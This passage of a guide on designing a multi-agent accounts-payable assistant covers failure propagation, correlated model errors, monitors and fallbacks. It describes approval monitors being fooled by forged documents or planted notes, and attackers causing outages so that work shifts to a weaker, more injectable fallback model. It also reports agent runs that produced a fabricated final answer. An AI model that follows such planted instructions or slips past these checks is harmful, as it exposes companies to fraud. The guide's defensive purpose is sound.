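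Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on tests with private questions. Even so, if a company was satisfied with the best models of a few months ago, an open model that now matches them should be capable enough to look up invoices and match them to purchase orders. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of such repetitive business work. Verint's choice of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, is an early example.

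None of these estimates measures the third grade. A model can be four months behind in capability and much further behind in resisting planted instructions, so the company has to test that resistance separately. The company also needs somewhere to run the model. Verint rejected some candidates because dedicated hosting outside the United States cost too much. A company that rents hosting depends on a supplier again, but that supplier is easier to replace.

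### The case against replaceability

Designing a system to work with every model can limit it to the features they all share. Verint's format includes a flag that shows when the model cannot answer. If the company had insisted on supporting OpenAI's two open-weight models, it might have had to simplify the format and give up a useful safeguard. The accounts assistant could similarly lose a provider's stricter checking of tool calls, or signed replies if providers begin to offer them.

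Some protections are specific to one model or provider. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tuned and tested an automated reviewer with their own coding agents, and the published error rates don't carry over to other combinations of reviewer and agent. Monitors that read a model's internal activity depend even more on the particular model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) examines ways to reduce the penalty when such a monitor is moved to another model. A company that switches models to save money may therefore have to replace some of its protections too.

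Testing is the largest recurring cost. Suppose a sudden loss of the model would cost the company £600 a day in extra work, and a tested second model would cut the interruption from 30 working days to three, saving £16,200. If such a loss happens once in ten years, the average saving is £1,620 a year, which is less than the £4,000 a year that quarterly tests would cost at £1,000 each.

Retirements change this calculation because they happen much more often and require the same tests. A small company can reasonably use one model and its special features, as long as it keeps the original emails, its own typed forms, rules outside the model and a set of recorded tasks. These make the next replacement cheaper without paying to keep a second model ready all year. A company that would lose far more than £600 a day has a better reason to pay for a second model.

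## How failures spread and when a second model helps

A second model can keep the accounts assistant running when the first is unavailable. Whether it also limits other failures depends on how they spread from one component to others, which is called failure propagation. This can happen in three ways: later components may accept a wrong result, an attacker may use the authority of a component they control, or an outage in one component may stop those that depend on it.

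### Three failures in the accounts assistant

Suppose the mailbox agent misreads a Hartley Print invoice and reports £14,200 instead of £4,200. The lead agent copies the figure into its request, and the payments agent proposes to pay it. Nobody has attacked the system, and every login is valid. The policy gate in front of the executor catches the error if it compares the amount with the purchase order. If there is no purchase order, a manager has to notice the error.

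A compromise is more dangerous because the attacker can do whatever the component is allowed to do. If other components accept its approvals, the attacker can also approve their own requests. In tests by Safin and colleagues, an independent policy at the executor stopped this. But payments made with a stolen bank login never reach the gate, so defending against malicious code like that in the LiteLLM compromise depends on keeping the login on a separate machine.

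When the model provider stops answering, invoices pile up, and retries can make the outage worse. If the orchestrator, the router and the provider's software kit each try three times, one request from the clerk can become 27 calls to a service that is already failing. A trust boundary can still keep the outage from causing a wrong result, even though there is no bad request for it to refuse.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and writes code. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter returned an error that ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. An accounts assistant with this fault might report that no invoices are due when it could not read any.

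### How far errors travel among agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of team structures. It covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with the same tools and prompts throughout. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a lead agent directed the others and checked their work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams had both a lead agent and direct messages between agents.

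| Structure | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. They failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure no longer had a significant link with performance.

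Teams still completed more tasks when something checked the agents' work before combining it. But the centralised teams did no better overall than a single agent, and they took almost four times as many turns. On WorkBench, a set of common business tasks, they completed 62.1% and the single agent 62.9%. A company should therefore split up its accounts assistant to separate permissions, not to reduce mistakes.

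Where an error enters matters more than the team's structure. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into question-answering tasks for six kinds of agent team, using three of Alibaba's Qwen models. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when only one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. In the accounts assistant, one agent's misreading of a supplier record is like the single-agent error, and a false account number in the record itself is like the shared error.

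Repetition can also make an error more convincing. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how agents adopt a false claim and finds that the chance of adoption rises with each mention by another agent. If each mention has a 20% chance of persuading an agent, three mentions have a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But all three mentions may come from the same email, in which case the second and third add no evidence.

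Agents seldom correct such errors even when they could. Wang and colleagues also had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, later evidence in the log contradicted the error, but in 60 of these the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error, usually because the agents' new plan rested on the same false belief. No person has checked Claude's reading of the logs, and a sample of failures leaves out the runs in which agents did correct themselves. Still, these results are a reason to put the comparison with the purchase order in code rather than rely on a later agent to notice a mismatch.

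### Two models and one wrong invoice

Using two different models looks like a natural remedy. Suppose each picks the wrong payee on 5% of difficult invoices, and the assistant pays only if both pick the same one. How often both fail depends on whether their mistakes coincide:

- If the models fail independently, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the invoices.
- If the second fails in 40% of the cases where the first does, both fail on 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%.

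Out of 10,000 such invoices, one model gets 500 wrong. Both models are wrong on 25 in the first case and 200 in the second. The second model is still useful in the latter case, but there are eight times as many joint failures as there would be if the models' errors were independent. Someone also has to settle the 6% of invoices on which exactly one model is wrong.

If two models are both wrong, they may choose different payees, and their disagreement exposes the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how often models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. If both models failed on 2% of invoices and chose the same wrong payee in 60% of those cases, 1.2% of invoices would be paid to the wrong payee with both models' approval.

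### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority of the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. They gave 27 programmers at two universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate, and the researchers ran the programs on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than independent programs would have. A few types of fault, mostly in difficult geometric calculations, caused the majority of the shared failures.

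*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification.

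Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed in the test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all three.

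For the accounts assistant, the specification is the company's policy. If the policy doesn't say what to do when two suppliers have nearly the same name, two models may well make the same guess. Clarifying the policy would probably help more than adding a third model.

### Shared errors among language models

Models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't provide the 40% used in the example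 above.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task. When one agent handed work to another that used the same model, both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. If the two agents failed equally often, the second failed on about 95% of the tasks where the first did. Some of this may be the first agent's error passing to the second, but a control pair that exchanged no messages also failed together far more often than chance would explain. Failures also remained strongly linked when the agents used models from different vendors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise finds that choosing models from different families barely reduces the errors they share.

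Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem, because a vote among them can't produce a right answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a mistake in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed.

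A vote can even do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. Weak models can also lower the score of a team that works together. In a small trial by Kim, Gu and colleagues, centrally led teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the strong model.

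### Different evidence instead of different models

For payments, what the reviewing models read seems to matter more than which models they are. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, had twelve small open-weight models from four families review proposed payments. Each model read one of three sources of evidence, such as the invoice, the company's supplier record or the supplier's online portal. When a forged document reliably led a model to approve a fraud, it did so only for models that had read that source. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern.

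Three excellent models that all read the forged Hartley Print email therefore protect against it about as well as one does. Zanolini instead proposes paying only if the approving models have between them read at least two sources. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%.

The rule failed when one planted note caused so many of the small models to reject a correct payment that the remaining approvals came from a single source. The rule would then have had to either block the payment or accept approvals that a forger could also obtain. Adding ordinary code to compare the payment's fields with the records solved this for the attacks tested, because a note cannot change the result of that comparison.

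The sources also have to be independent. If the false account number is already in the supplier record, the record matches the email, and the fraudulent payment passes the two-source rule.

### Containing a failure

Some failures will get past every reviewer, so the system also needs limits on how much damage they can do. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time, and a spending limit caps their total value. Suppose a fault makes the assistant propose a wrong payment of £400 every minute. Without a limit, it could lose £24,000 in an hour. With a limit of £5,000 a week, the gate stops it after 12 payments. The limit also blocks correct payments, so genuine small invoices then have to wait until a person has looked at the problem.

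A circuit breaker is an automatic cut-off that acts after repeated faults. For a model provider, it could work as follows:

1. Requests pass normally while the breaker counts errors.
2. After five errors in a minute, it refuses new requests at once, which prevents a flood of retries.
3. After ten minutes it lets one test request through. If that succeeds, normal service resumes. If not, it waits again.

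This design suits outages, but a compromised agent rarely produces errors of that kind, because its calls are correctly formatted. A second breaker should therefore count refusals by the policy gate, such as proposed payments to accounts that don't match the supplier record. After three refusals in a day, it could alert the clerk and suspend payments, at first only to the supplier concerned, so that a fraudster can't stop all the company's payments by sending three bad invoices. Only a person should be able to reset it, since a compromised agent could easily pass an automatic test.

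Separate queues keep a problem in one kind of work from holding up another. If ten thousand junk emails arrive overnight, they should fill the mailbox agent's queue without delaying payments that the manager has already approved. Separate credentials limit the damage from a stolen login. A thief who steals the mailbox login can still do harm by reading the company's email, but he can't use that login to make payments.

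Undo works well for files and records inside the company, but it can cause further harm outside it. Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, and return to the latest one after a crash. Suppose the assistant pays Hartley Print and crashes before it records the payment. The checkpoint restores its memory to a time before the payment, but the bank still has the order, so the assistant pays again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that a single approval can cover both payments.

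Banks can normally recognise a repeated order by its reference number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this protection fails when the model writes the reference, because it writes a different one after being restored from a checkpoint. In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that returned to a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not. They also reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The executor should therefore supply the reference, and restoring a checkpoint should never bring back an old copy of the approval record.

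Returning to an earlier state may not remove the original error either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. After a breaker stops the assistant, someone should check its notes and instructions before restarting it.

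### Falling back to a weaker model

Many routers can automatically send requests to another model when the first one fails. The clerk may not notice the switch, which is intended but dangerous, because the replacement may be much easier to manipulate with planted instructions. In Zanolini's tests, planted notes made the small models and the larger open model DeepSeek-V3.2 block correct payments, while three leading closed models ignored the notes in all but one case. This is only indirect evidence about fraud, because a model that follows a planted instruction to block a payment might not follow one to make a payment. But the Trajectory Labs tests, which used attacks meant to cause serious harm, also found large differences between models.

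Even a rarely used fallback can account for much of the risk. Suppose planted instructions succeed 0.1% of the time against the main model and 6% of the time against the fallback, which handles 2% of the work. If attacks arrive evenly through the year, the overall success rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 6% ≈ 0.22%

The fallback has more than doubled the risk. An attacker who knows about it can wait for an outage, when his chance of success rises to 6%. He might also cause one, for example by sending enough email to use up the company's allowance with the main provider.

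The gate should therefore give the assistant fewer permissions when the model changes. A fallback model that has not passed the company's injection tests could sort email and prepare payments for the clerk, but not pay anyone or change a supplier record. A person would handle payments that can't wait.

The restriction works only if the gate can identify which model answered. A company that can't verify this should limit the assistant to permissions suitable for the weakest model the router may use.

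### What replacing a model changes

If one model replaces another with the same 5% error rate, the assistant still gets 5% of the invoices wrong, even if the two models never make the same mistake. The benefit in the joint-failure calculation requires running both models on every invoice and comparing their answers.

| Failure | Effect of switching models | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has an outage or withdraws the model | Restores service, if the second model is tested and has a separate connection | Waiting queues and payment by hand |
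| A mistake peculiar to one model | May remove it, but may bring others | Checks against the purchase order and supplier record |
| A false record or an ambiguous rule | Little, since both models work from it | An independent source, or a clearer rule |
| Planted instructions | Better or worse, depending on the model | Provenance labels, narrow permissions and the policy gate |
| A hostile plugin or router, or stolen credentials | None | Separate credentials and new keys |
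| A payment repeated after a restore | None | One lasting reference and approval record |

Being able to replace the model therefore protects the company mainly against losing a supplier, but it can also help staff find the cause of an error. If the assistant proposes to pay the wrong account, staff can give a second model the same emails, records and instructions in a test system. If the second model proposes the same payment, staff should first check the records and the company's rules. If it doesn't, the first model may be at fault, but a record could still be false, so staff should check the records before paying anyone.
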